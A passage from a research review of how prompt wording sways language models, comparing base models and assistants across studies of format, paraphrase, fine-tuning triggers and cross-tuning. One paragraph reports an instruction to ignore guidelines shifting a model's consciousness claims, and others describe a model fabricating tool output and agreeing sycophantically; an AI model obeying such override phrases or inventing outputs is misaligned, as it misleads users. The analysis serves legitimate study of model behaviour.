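|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.4 | Not applicable |
| After instruction tuning | 8.8 | 52.0 |
| After preference optimisation | 8.0 | 30.8 |
| Final assistant | 12.8 | 33.2 |

With plain text, the gap hardly changed from the base model to the assistant, but the chat template made it several times larger. The negated frame gives the model information about itself, and an assistant should pay attention to what a user tells it, so the larger gap may come from better use of that information. If so, the result doesn't necessarily contradict the source-mixture account, which predicts that a template marking one consistent speaker should reduce wording sensitivity.

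Asking for a one-word answer comes closer to changing only the format. When the final assistant was asked the plain question "Are you conscious?", it said no in 23 of 25 replies and yes in 2. When the prompt also asked for one word without hedging, it said no in 15 and yes in 9. Telling it to ignore its guidelines had a larger effect. It then claimed consciousness in 19 of 25 replies, compared with 3 of 25 for the model after instruction tuning alone.

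The models in this study have between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than current assistants. The questions also cover only one subject, and it is an unusual one because post-training examples contain so many prepared statements about what an AI is. Knowing where those statements come from does little to explain why a model's arithmetic or reading comprehension changes with the wording.

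### Do base models know that there is a task?

A base model may not treat a question as a request for an answer. Its sensitivity to wording could therefore come from an unclear task, and might disappear once the task was clear.

Some of the sensitivity to format seems to arise because a bad format often stops the model from attempting the task. When Sclar and colleagues required the output to begin with the right answer, the median spread in accuracy across formats was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy under this scoring was closely correlated with how often the model gave any valid answer, at 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama 2 and above 0.93 for Falcon. The correlation was just as high for the instruction-tuned Falcon, so the problem was not limited to base models.

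However, the median spread of 7.5 points comes from comparing only the valid answers, so a model could not lose points by writing something irrelevant. The prompts also included worked examples, which show a base model the task and the answer format. If confusion about the task were the main cause, five examples should have reduced the spread much more than one, but the largest Llama 2 model's spread barely changed.

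Completion-style prompts also avoid the problem, because a prompt like "The capital of Poland is" contains no instruction to misunderstand. Most of the larger base models were still highly sensitive to changes in such prompts. In Pythia, the swing between templates tended to grow with model size, even though the larger models understood the prompts better. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false statement to say that the capital was *not* the named city, the smallest Pythia model still preferred that city in 97% of prompts, compared with 96% before the change, while the largest model's rate fell from 51% to 9%. The largest model also had the largest swing between templates, although it handled "not" much better.

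The objection still partly applies to prompts that contain a false statement. The model has to infer, partly from the phrasing, whether the text calls for the stated answer or the true one. The source-mixture account says wording sensitivity arises this way, so confusion about the task and human phrasing patterns are not entirely separate explanations. But the swings may overstate how much a base model's answers would vary if the prompt made clear which answer was expected.

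### How strong is the evidence for each kind of change?

The strongest evidence that base models are sensitive to wording is about prompt format, and it comes from dozens of tasks and models with up to 70 billion weights. There is also strong evidence that they are sensitive to phrases that hint at where an answer should come from, such as "of course", but it covers only questions about capitals.

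There is less evidence of sensitivity to close paraphrases. It comes mainly from the single-word changes that Leidinger and colleagues tested in OPT and from the possessive template in Pythia, and both had inconsistent effects. Some base models are clearly sensitive to close paraphrases, but the usual size of the effect is uncertain.

The largest base models in any of these experiments, OPT and Bloom, date from 2022. Companies rarely release the base models behind their leading assistants, so outside researchers cannot run the same tests on them.

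## Does post-training reduce, add or reshape the sensitivity?

Most people use only post-trained models, so the sensitivity of base models matters to them only if it survives post-training. The source-mixture account predicts that post-training weakens this sensitivity, because an assistant always replies as the same speaker. But post-training data has its own links between phrasings and responses, which could add sensitivity. Researchers have found that post-training can reduce sensitivity, increase it and create new triggers.

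### A small reduction in many models

The broadest evidence for a reduction comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They tested 50 open models, including 15 base models and the assistants made from them. They measured how the words of a question combine to produce an answer, rather than comparing only the final answers. The way the words combine can change even when the answer stays the same.

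They start with a multiple-choice question inside a template, which supplies labels such as "Answers:" and "A." The score for a prompt is

$$v = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. They then replace some words of the question and options with a mask token and compute the score again. They do this for every possible subset of the words, so a question with $n$ words has $2^n$ versions. The template stays visible throughout.

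The interaction effect of a set of words $S$ is what those words add together beyond what smaller groups of them already add:

$$I_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(x_L),$$

where $x_L$ is the input with only the words in $L$ visible. For two words $a$ and $b$, this is

$$I_{\{a,b\}} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}).$$

Qin and colleagues give the example of the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. Suppose the score is 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.3 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both visible. The interaction effect is then 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5. Adding the words' separate effects, 0.2 and 0.3, to this interaction effect gives the full score of 2.0.

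The effects always add up to the score exactly, for any model and any number of words. This follows from the algebra, so it doesn't show that models work by combining words in this way. The largest 3% to 5% of the effects closely reproduce the scores, which is better support. The full method also includes a second type of interaction, which counts when at least one word in a set is visible.

To compare two templates, the researchers rescale the effects under each template to sizes between 0 and 1, keeping their signs. They then take the set $\Omega$ of interactions whose rescaled size is above 0.1 under at least one template. If $a_S$ and $b_S$ are the rescaled effects of $S$ under the two templates, the sensitivity for one question and one pair of templates is

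$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{S \in \Omega} \frac{|a_S - b_S|}{\left(|a_S| + |b_S|\right)/2}.$$

The final measure, IPS, averages this over questions and pairs of templates. Each interaction contributes 0 if it doesn't change and 2 if it disappears or changes sign. In one example from the paper, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" lowered the effect of "lay" and "eggs" from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which contributes about 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed sign, from 0.5175 to −0.0594, so it contributes 2.

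Fourteen of the 15 assistants had a lower IPS than their base models. These are some of the pairs:

| Model | Base | Assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.716 | 1.691 | −0.025 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.628 | 1.541 | −0.087 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.507 | 1.433 | −0.074 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.655 | 1.473 | −0.182 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.752 | 1.631 | −0.121 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.578 | 1.368 | −0.210 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.555 | 1.425 | −0.130 |
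| OLMoE 7B | 1.711 | 1.723 | +0.012 |

Post-training consistently reduces sensitivity, but only slightly. Over all 15 pairs, average sensitivity fell from 1.65 to 1.56, or about 5%. In Llama 2, model size mattered more than post-training, since the 70B base model was less sensitive than the 13B assistant.

A 5% fall in IPS does not mean that 5% fewer answers change. IPS counts an interaction that moves from slightly positive to slightly negative as much as a complete reversal of a strong one. In example questions where the model's answer stayed the same, between 60% and 80% of the important interactions were unstable. Still, models with a lower IPS also tended to give more consistent answers, which users would notice.

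The reduction does not show up in every internal measure. Qin and colleagues also compared the models' final hidden states under different templates, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The states were more alike in the assistant for seven pairs and in the base model for eight. The researchers conclude that such comparisons are too coarse to measure sensitivity, which is also a problem for Liu and Chu's argument about dispersal.

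All of these figures are about formatting, since the five templates differ only in capitals, colons and the style of the option letters. To test paraphrases, the researchers reworded open-ended instructions, for example changing "who are bald or balding" to "that are losing their hair or bald". They report that the assistants were again less sensitive. But their measure compares the same combinations of words in two prompts, and a paraphrase replaces some of the words. The paper doesn't explain how the measure matches the old words to the new ones, so this result is harder to interpret than the one for formatting.

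Qin and colleagues suggest that assistants are steadier because instruction tuning teaches them what a template is for, so they can focus on the question. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced IPS, and for most models the first example helped most. Both instruction tuning and examples make the task clearer, so these results support the idea that some of a base model's sensitivity comes from uncertainty about the task. The same idea may explain why Sclar and colleagues saw little improvement between one example and five.

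The source-mixture account predicts a sharper fall than 5%, but the prompts printed in the paper contain no chat template to mark the speaker.

### An increase after conventional instruction tuning

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, who developed the POSIX index, found increases in sensitivity in a later paper, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025). They fine-tuned five base models, with one to eight billion weights, on each of three instruction datasets, which ranged from 1,000 to 150,000 examples.

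Conventional instruction tuning trains a model to predict the response but not the prompt. The researchers varied this by giving each part its own weight. For one example with prompt $p$ and response $r$, the loss is proportional to

$$-\lambda_p \sum_j \log P(p_j \mid p_{<j}) - \lambda_r \sum_j \log P(r_j \mid p, r_{<j}),$$

where $p_{<j}$ and $r_{<j}$ are the tokens before position $j$. Conventional tuning sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. The researchers tried 35 combinations of weights for each model and dataset, which made 525 fine-tuned models. They then computed POSIX from 5,000 prompts and their variants, which included spelling errors, rewordings and changes of format.

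Conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than the base models they came from, and for Llama 3 8B this was true with all three datasets. Conventional tuning produced the least sensitive model in only 1 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but this is less informative because each comparison included 35 settings, so any one setting would rarely come first.

Giving the response less weight during instruction tuning consistently reduced sensitivity. This suggests that the effect of instruction tuning depends on how strongly it pushes a model towards the example responses. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that full weight makes models more likely to memorise patterns in those responses.

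Conventional instruction tuning also made the prompts less probable to the models, as measured by perplexity, while the probability of the example responses stayed much the same in most cases. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the lower prompt probability may harm a model's understanding of instructions, but they did not test whether it causes the extra sensitivity.

### Why the two results disagree

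Llama 3 8B had the second-largest reduction in sensitivity among the 15 pairs that Qin and colleagues tested, yet it became more sensitive with every dataset that Chatterjee and colleagues used. Differences between base models therefore cannot explain all of the conflict between the two studies, which also used different post-training, prompts and measures.

Qin and colleagues tested assistants released by the models' developers, many of them trained with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning. Chatterjee and colleagues measured POSIX after a single round of instruction tuning on public data. Perhaps a short round of tuning adds sensitivity that more extensive training later removes.

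The prompts could also matter, because the variants used for POSIX include spelling errors and the five templates do not. If typos generally affect assistants more than base models, as they did in the Llama 2 survey experiments by Tjuatja and colleagues, a test with many typos could show that post-training increases sensitivity even when a test of formatting shows that it reduces sensitivity.

The third possibility is that post-training makes models more confident, which would affect the two measures differently. Suppose a base model chooses between two one-token answers. It gives the right one a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another. After post-training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Both models switch from the right answer to the wrong one, so their accuracy changes in the same way. But the POSIX value rises from

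$$\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$$

to

$$\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20.$$

The scores that Qin and colleagues use also grow, by a factor of about 5.4. If post-training multiplied all the scores by this factor, including those for masked prompts, every interaction would grow by the same factor, and rescaling would cancel the change, so IPS would stay the same. A model that became more confident and slightly steadier could therefore have a higher POSIX and a lower IPS.

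Neither paper tests this explanation. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the probability of the example responses changed little in most models. But POSIX uses responses each model writes itself, and the probability of those could still have risen. Applying both measures to the same models and prompts, and counting how often the answers change, would show which explanation is right.

### New triggers in the fine-tuning data

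Averages like these can hide new effects that post-training creates. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that such effects are common. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If the prompts in one dataset happen to share a format or style, a model may learn to produce that dataset's behaviour whenever it meets that format or style.

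Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 has a striking sensitivity of this kind. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The researchers then asked about a similar sum in many different ways, 20 times each:

| Prompt | Replies that said no |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it accurate that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? Answer only yes or no. | 95% |
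| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

"Is it correct that" and "Is it true that" mean the same thing here, but Haiku gives opposite answers to them. The sum is easy and Haiku can evidently do it, so neither missing knowledge nor an unclear task explains the difference. A tendency to contradict users, learned in post-training, seems a likely cause. But the researchers could not trace the cause because Anthropic has not published Haiku's training data.

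They could do so for Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1, because the institute released all its post-training data. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 of its fine-tuning examples contain this pattern, and when a prompt has parts numbered 1 and 2, the response includes the phrase 93% of the time.

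Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model with different numbers of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it removed. When none of the fine-tuning examples contained the phrase, the model never used it. When some did, how often the model used it depended on the mixture of examples. Because only the fine-tuning data varied, pretraining cannot explain the differences between these models. The experiment is clear evidence of a cause in post-training, although the behaviour is harmless and a two-part problem differs from a one-part problem in more than wording.

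A second set of training experiments examined wrong answers from a model trained on Tülu 3's data, which includes about 250 examples that correct a false premise in a question, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also learned to reject true premises in similarly worded questions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. Removing the 250 examples reduced the problem, and so did adding examples with true premises and normal answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false premises, so the developers could have taught the intended behaviour with less of this side effect.

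Two other tests gave Tülu 3 the same problem in different formats, which is closer to wording sensitivity in the strict sense. In one of its mathematics training datasets, prompts often contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, and responses often use a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run this tool, so it makes up the output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems increased its attempts to use the tool by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The habit persisted through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

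In the other test, the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a dataset that asks for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was not trained on Tülu's data, hardly changed. The style therefore does not harm every model. But Qwen2 also had different pretraining, so another assistant made from Llama 3.1 would have been a better comparison.

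Single words can also work as triggers. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain the model without that data, but it closely resembles the source-mixture account. If the sources in the formula are fine-tuning datasets instead of exam papers and forums, the formula should give the coding dataset a weight of about 0.85 when a prompt contains "elucidate".

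This helps explain why post-training need not remove wording sensitivity. The assistant is supposed to be a single speaker, but it behaves differently in each dataset, and the wording of a prompt is still a good clue to which dataset the prompt resembles. A model can therefore learn links between phrasings and responses that don't come from human habits in the pretraining text. Pretraining may still affect how widely those links generalize. For example, if the model learned in pretraining to group "elucidate" with other formal words, a response linked to "elucidate" may extend to those words too.

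These experiments don't show how much of an assistant's ordinary sensitivity comes from such triggers, because the researchers used an automated search designed to find failures, not a fair sample of conversations. Many of the failures also persisted after small rewordings, which suggests that the model was reacting to something broader than the exact wording, such as the topic or the type of request. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the instructions that Claude receives before a conversation, greatly reduced failure rates in the Claude models tested. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the learned habits in Tülu 3 and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

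### Why base models and assistants need the same prompt

Post-training could also change how a model uses information it already has. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this with the question of whether a person or an AI wrote a given German text, which has little to do with wording. It compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with the assistants made from them.

Laubrock measured how much more probable each model found the answer "AI" than "human" for every text. From these values, the study computed

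$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher value than a randomly chosen human text, and $z$ converts that probability to a position on the normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means chance, and a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to ranking about 76% of such pairs correctly. A negative $d'$ means that the model tends to find human texts more AI-like than AI texts.

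Each assistant answered the question twice, once in the plain text format given to the base model and once with its chat template. These are four of the 18 comparisons:

| Model and texts | Base model, plain text | Assistant, plain text | Assistant, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, textbook summaries | +1.64 | +0.68 | +0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B, newspaper articles | −0.36 | −1.01 | −1.30 |
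| OLMo 3 7B, newspaper articles | +0.60 | +0.04 | −0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B, chat messages | −0.07 | +0.28 | +0.03 |

Comparing a base model in plain text with an assistant in its chat template changes both the model's weights and the prompt. For Gemma, sensitivity falls by 1.37 in that comparison. It falls by 0.96 when both models get plain text, so the change in weights accounts for that much of the fall and the template for the other 0.41. For OLMo 2, sensitivity rises by 0.35 when both models get the same prompt, but by only 0.10 when the base model gets plain text and the assistant gets its chat template.

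This control is especially important for research on wording because a chat template changes the prompt's format. Without the control, an experimenter could mistake a reaction to the template for an effect of training. But people rarely give assistants plain prompts, and Šekrst's results for OLMo show how much the template can change an assistant's reaction to framing. A good study therefore needs to test assistants both with and without the chat template.

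With the same plain prompt, the assistant did worse than the base model in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change in $d'$ across the six model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). The models still contained the information needed to tell AI texts from human ones, but post-training had changed how it affected their answers. Simple classifiers trained on the models' hidden states could separate the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the type of text.

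Laubrock then tested whether the result depended on the wording of the prompt. Paraphrasing the prompt or placing the question before the text hardly changed the average effect of post-training, but individual comparisons changed much more. Moving the question to the front altered the measured effect in each comparison by 0.30 on average, which is large next to the effect's average size of 0.43. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline under all three prompts. This variation across wordings is what one would expect if post-training reshapes sensitivity. It also means a study with a single prompt can easily get the direction of the effect wrong for a particular model.

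On another task, several base models represented whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, but used this in their answers only after post-training. Post-training also made models react more strongly to facts in the prompt. When the stated share of AI texts rose from 20% to 80%, most assistants shifted their answers by more than the change in odds justified, while base models shifted theirs by less. Any rewording that adds a hint could therefore affect an assistant more than its base model, even if the assistant is steadier under a paraphrase that keeps the meaning the same.

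A small amount of fine-tuning data changed how a model used its information. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. The added examples improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook texts but reversed its judgements of chat messages. Its answers on chat messages followed features that distinguish AI from human writing in news but indicate the opposite in casual messages. As with Tülu 3, the model learned a rule that worked for its training examples and applied it where it didn't work.

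### Inherited, added or both

An assistant's sensitivity to a particular wording may come from its base model, from post-training or from both. Both probably contribute to OLMo's reaction to the statement that it has no inner life. In Šekrst's experiments, the assistant reacted about as strongly as the base model when the prompt was plain text, so that part of the reaction could be inherited. The assistant reacted much more strongly with the chat template, a format the base model never learned to use, so the increase probably comes from post-training.

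Even the similar reactions to plain text do not prove that the assistant inherited its sensitivity from the base model. Post-training could have weakened the original reaction and taught the model a new one of about the same size. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as when post-training made some of the model families tested by Fouilhé and colleagues rely more on memorised facts and others less. Comparing one base model with one assistant cannot rule out these possibilities. Cross-tuning gives different base models the same fine-tuning data, so it can show whether the differences between them remain after fine-tuning.

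## Can the effects of pretraining and post-training be separated?

Suppose a base model has a spread of 30 points across a set of wordings, and the assistant made from it has a spread of 12. Post-training might have removed 18 points and added none, so that all 12 remaining points come from the base model. Or it might have removed 25 and added 7, so that only 5 of the 12 do. Both cases produce the same totals, so we can't use the totals alone to work out how much of the assistant's sensitivity comes from each stage.

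Different stages of post-training can have opposing effects. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* reports that OLMo's safety-related values became stronger during instruction tuning, then weakened during preference optimisation, mostly because the model refused less. A comparison of the base model with the final assistant would show only the net change.

### Comparing wordings one at a time

The effects of individual wordings contain more information than the spread. In these invented scores, both assistants have a spread of 12 points:

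| Wording | Base model | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 76% | 72% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 68% | 76% |
| 4 | 45% | 64% | 68% |

Let $e_i$ be a model's accuracy under wording $i$ minus its average accuracy. A regression of the assistant's effects on the base model's effects fits the equation

$$e_i^{\text{assistant}} = b\, e_i^{\text{base}} + r_i,$$

where $b$ is the fraction of the base model's effects that carries over and $r_i$ is whatever that fraction leaves unexplained. For assistant A, $b$ is 0.4 and every $r_i$ is zero, so each effect has shrunk to 40% of its original size. For assistant B, $b$ is zero. Its effects have no linear relation to the base model's, so they look new.

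Even this comparison can mislead. Suppose post-training cut every effect to a sixth of its size, leaving 5 of the 30 points, and then added 7 points that favoured the same wordings in the same proportions. The result would be identical to assistant A, and the regression would wrongly suggest that everything came from the base model. Only an experiment that changes one stage and keeps the other fixed can rule this out. Noise in the base model's scores causes the opposite error, because it pulls $b$ towards zero and so understates the base model's contribution.

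*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies such a regression to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. It measures how much each head contributes to a model's agreement with a wrong answer in the prompt. The slope was 1.01 for heads in the late layers, so instruction tuning left their effects almost unchanged. It was 1.33 for heads in the early layers, so tuning strengthened effects that the base model already had. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) is more directly relevant to wording sensitivity because it tests several wordings of each instruction. In three model families, the heads it identifies largely overlap between the base and instruction-tuned versions, but this overlap does not guarantee that the same wordings work best for both.

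Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, compared answers question by question at four stages of OLMo 3 7B. They sampled 30 answers to each of 4,442 requests, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and counted the model as biased on a request if one answer made up more than 65% of the samples. They then placed the same choice in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They called the bias deep if the answer usually returned in these scenarios, and shallow if it did not.

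Deep biases became only slightly more common during post-training, rising from 9.8% of requests in the base model to 12.6% in the final model. Shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 25.0% after instruction tuning and to 38.9% in the final model. The instruction-tuned model's deeper biases were also more likely to match the base model's top answer. The two models agreed on 62.3% of requests with the highest depth scores and 20.7% of those with the lowest.

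Shallow biases, which depend on how the question is asked, mostly appear after pretraining. This seems to count against the pretraining explanation. But a model counts as biased only if it strongly favours one answer, so if post-training simply makes a model more confident, shallow biases will become more common even if its preferences depend on the prompt no more than before. The scenarios also change more than the wording. For example, a birthday invitation is a reason to pick a pretty butterfly.

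Matching answers from a base model and its instruction-tuned version don't prove that the tuned model inherited its preference from pretraining. Both models favour "Monarch", but the instruction-tuning data includes a request for a random popular butterfly with the answer "monarch". The tuned model could have kept the preference from pretraining, learned it again during tuning, or both.

### Swapping the instruction data

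*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports the best-known experiment that varies pretraining and fine-tuning separately. It used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a mixture that includes many conversations with assistants. Google had fine-tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, to make Flan-T5. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model separately on each dataset, which they call cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, producing 12 models.

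They tested every model for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For 30 of them, an existing benchmark supplied 1,000 test cases per bias. Each case has a neutral control prompt and a treatment prompt that adds something that should trigger the bias. For example, the control prompt for anchoring asks a manager what percentage of some equipment to allocate to a project. The treatment prompt first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?"

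If $a_1$ is the answer to the control and $a_2$ the answer to the treatment, the score in its simplified form is

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)},$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction the bias predicts. If a model answers 50% to the control and 70% to the treatment, its anchoring score is 20/70, or about 0.29. For the other two biases, the score is the difference between the two conditions in how often the model picks a particular option.

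Each model then has a list of 32 scores, and the researchers treated these lists as points in space. If the backbone matters most, models with the same backbone should lie close together whatever their instruction data. The silhouette score measures this. For each model, let $a$ be its average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group. The silhouette is

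$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

averaged over the models. It is 1 for two tight, distant groups and about 0 when the groups overlap completely. Itzhak and colleagues also computed it from 6,000 scores, one for each of the benchmark's 30 biases in each of its 200 scenarios.

| How the models are grouped | From 32 bias scores | From 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By backbone | 0.104 | 0.066 |
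| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

A clustering algorithm that was not given the labels also split the models into two groups that nearly matched their backbones, with two exceptions at the scenario level. The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning adjusts them only slightly.

### How much larger is the backbone's effect?

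The silhouettes support the claim that backbone matters more than instruction data, but all of them are low. A value of 0.104 means that a typical model is only about 10% closer to models with its own backbone than to the others. This is partly due to noise, because random differences between seeds push all the models apart, including those in the same group, so a low silhouette is compatible with a real and fairly large effect. The ratio of 0.104 to 0.028 does not show how much each stage contributes, because a silhouette does not divide variation between causes.

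The average scores in Itzhak and colleagues' appendix allow a rough version of such a division, though they do not report one. For each bias, the backbone's effect is the average for the OLMo models minus the average for the T5 models, and the data's effect is the average for Tulu-2 minus the average for Flan. The interaction is half the difference between the data's effect on OLMo and its effect on T5. Squaring each of these and adding up the squares over the 32 biases gives about 0.56 for the backbone, 0.38 for the data and 0.32 for the interaction.

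Random variation between seeds would contribute about 0.20 to each total. Subtracting it leaves about 0.37 for the backbone, 0.18 for the instruction data and 0.13 for their interaction. These figures are imprecise with only three seeds, but they suggest that the backbone has about twice the effect of the instruction data. They also suggest that "minor adjustments" is too strong a claim, since the instruction data and the interaction together have nearly as large an effect as the backbone. Because the interaction belongs to neither stage alone, even a fully crossed experiment can't divide the effect exactly between pretraining and post-training.

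The balance also varies widely between biases. The table gives the average scores for the cross-tuned models, and its last two columns give the scores for the developers' own fully tuned models.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Developers' OLMo | Google's Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
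| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The framing effect, a change of choice when the same facts are described differently, is the bias most relevant to wording sensitivity. In the cross-tuned models, it clearly varies with the backbone, and OLMo and T5 differ greatly. In the fully tuned models, that large difference disappears, and T5 even scores slightly higher. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, varies with the backbone in both sets of models. Loss aversion varies with the instruction data in the cross-tuned models, but the developers' OLMo, also tuned on Tulu-2, shows none.

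Cross-tuned models are only moderately good stand-ins for real assistants. When Itzhak and colleagues tuned a pretrained model on its original dataset and averaged the results over seeds, the correlation across biases with the developers' own tuned version was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They describe the original patterns as largely preserved, but these correlations account for only 24% and 35% of the variance.

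### Were the biases there before fine-tuning?

Before fine-tuning, the two base models showed almost no bias on the measures for which the paper gives their scores. An asterisk marks a score significantly different from zero.

| Measure | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13* | 0.09* | 0.17* |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32* | −0.03 | 0.50* |
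| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53* | 0.03 | 0.39* |

Itzhak and colleagues explain this by proposing that pretraining creates a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. They assume this in the causal diagram behind their design, partly because their earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (2024), had found weaker biases in pretrained models. They infer the latent bias from the resemblance between fine-tuned models with the same backbone, and do not measure it directly.

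The near-zero scores don't rule out a latent bias, because the base models may have been answering almost at random. On MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing gives 25%, OLMo scored 28.6% and T5 23.0%.

But the resemblance after fine-tuning could also arise because the two backbones learn different things from the same examples. For instance, a model that follows long scenarios better might respond more strongly to the added sentence in a treatment prompt, even if it had no tendency towards the bias before fine-tuning. Pretraining would still influence the result, but fine-tuning would have created the bias.

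Evidence is mixed on whether behaviours that appear after fine-tuning come from the examples that display them. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the examples that displayed a behaviour, such as bold formatting or presenting both sides of an issue, from OLMo's instruction-tuning data and retrained the model. Most of the behaviours hardly changed. A behaviour that first appears after fine-tuning may therefore have been latent in the pretrained model, though other fine-tuning examples could also have taught it indirectly. *Chunky Post-Training* found the opposite for the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the model stopped producing when the examples containing it were removed.

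### What changes along with the backbone

Replacing OLMo with T5 changes much more than the pretraining text. T5 has one network component that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer, while OLMo uses a single component for both. OLMo was pretrained to predict the next token, and T5 to fill in missing stretches of text. The models also differ in size and in how they split text into tokens. Any of these differences could produce the backbone's effect, so the experiment does not show that the pretraining text caused it, let alone human phrasing in that text.

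Even the fine-tuning differed slightly between the two backbones. Itzhak and colleagues kept most of each model's original settings, so OLMo trained on about 700,000 examples, counting repeats, and T5 on about a million. T5 also had a limit of 1,024 tokens for an instruction and 128 for an answer. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), who created the Tulu-2 dataset, report in *Camels in a Changing Climate* that its average example is 1,097 tokens long, so T5 was probably not trained on the ends of many answers.

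The two instruction datasets overlap, since about 100,000 of the 326,154 examples in Tulu-2 come from Flan. This makes the instruction data look less important than it would if the datasets shared no examples.

A second comparison, by Itzhak and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It used six models that other groups had made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Both backbones are decoder-only models pretrained to predict the next token, so neither a different pretraining objective nor T5's encoder-decoder design can explain the result. The silhouette score, which is higher when groups are more distinct, was calculated from the models' scenario scores. It was 0.096 when models were grouped by backbone, 0.014 when grouped by instruction data and −0.001 when grouped at random.

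This replication shows the same pattern as the main experiment, but it is small. There are ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so any given split would rank first by chance one time in ten. The datasets overlap again, since ShareGPT supplied 114,046 of the examples in Tulu-2. The tuning recipes also varied between groups, and the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral have not released their pretraining text.

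Itzhak and colleagues list several limitations. Their main experiment used only two pretrained models, with different architectures, and two instruction datasets. They used a method that needs less compute than full fine-tuning, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They also say that pretraining models from scratch would have strengthened the case but cost too much. Experiments that change the pretraining text itself would address the confounding directly.

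The design nevertheless shows that the same instruction data does not make different backbones behave alike, at least with this amount of tuning. Something fixed before instruction tuning still affects which biases a model shows and their direction.

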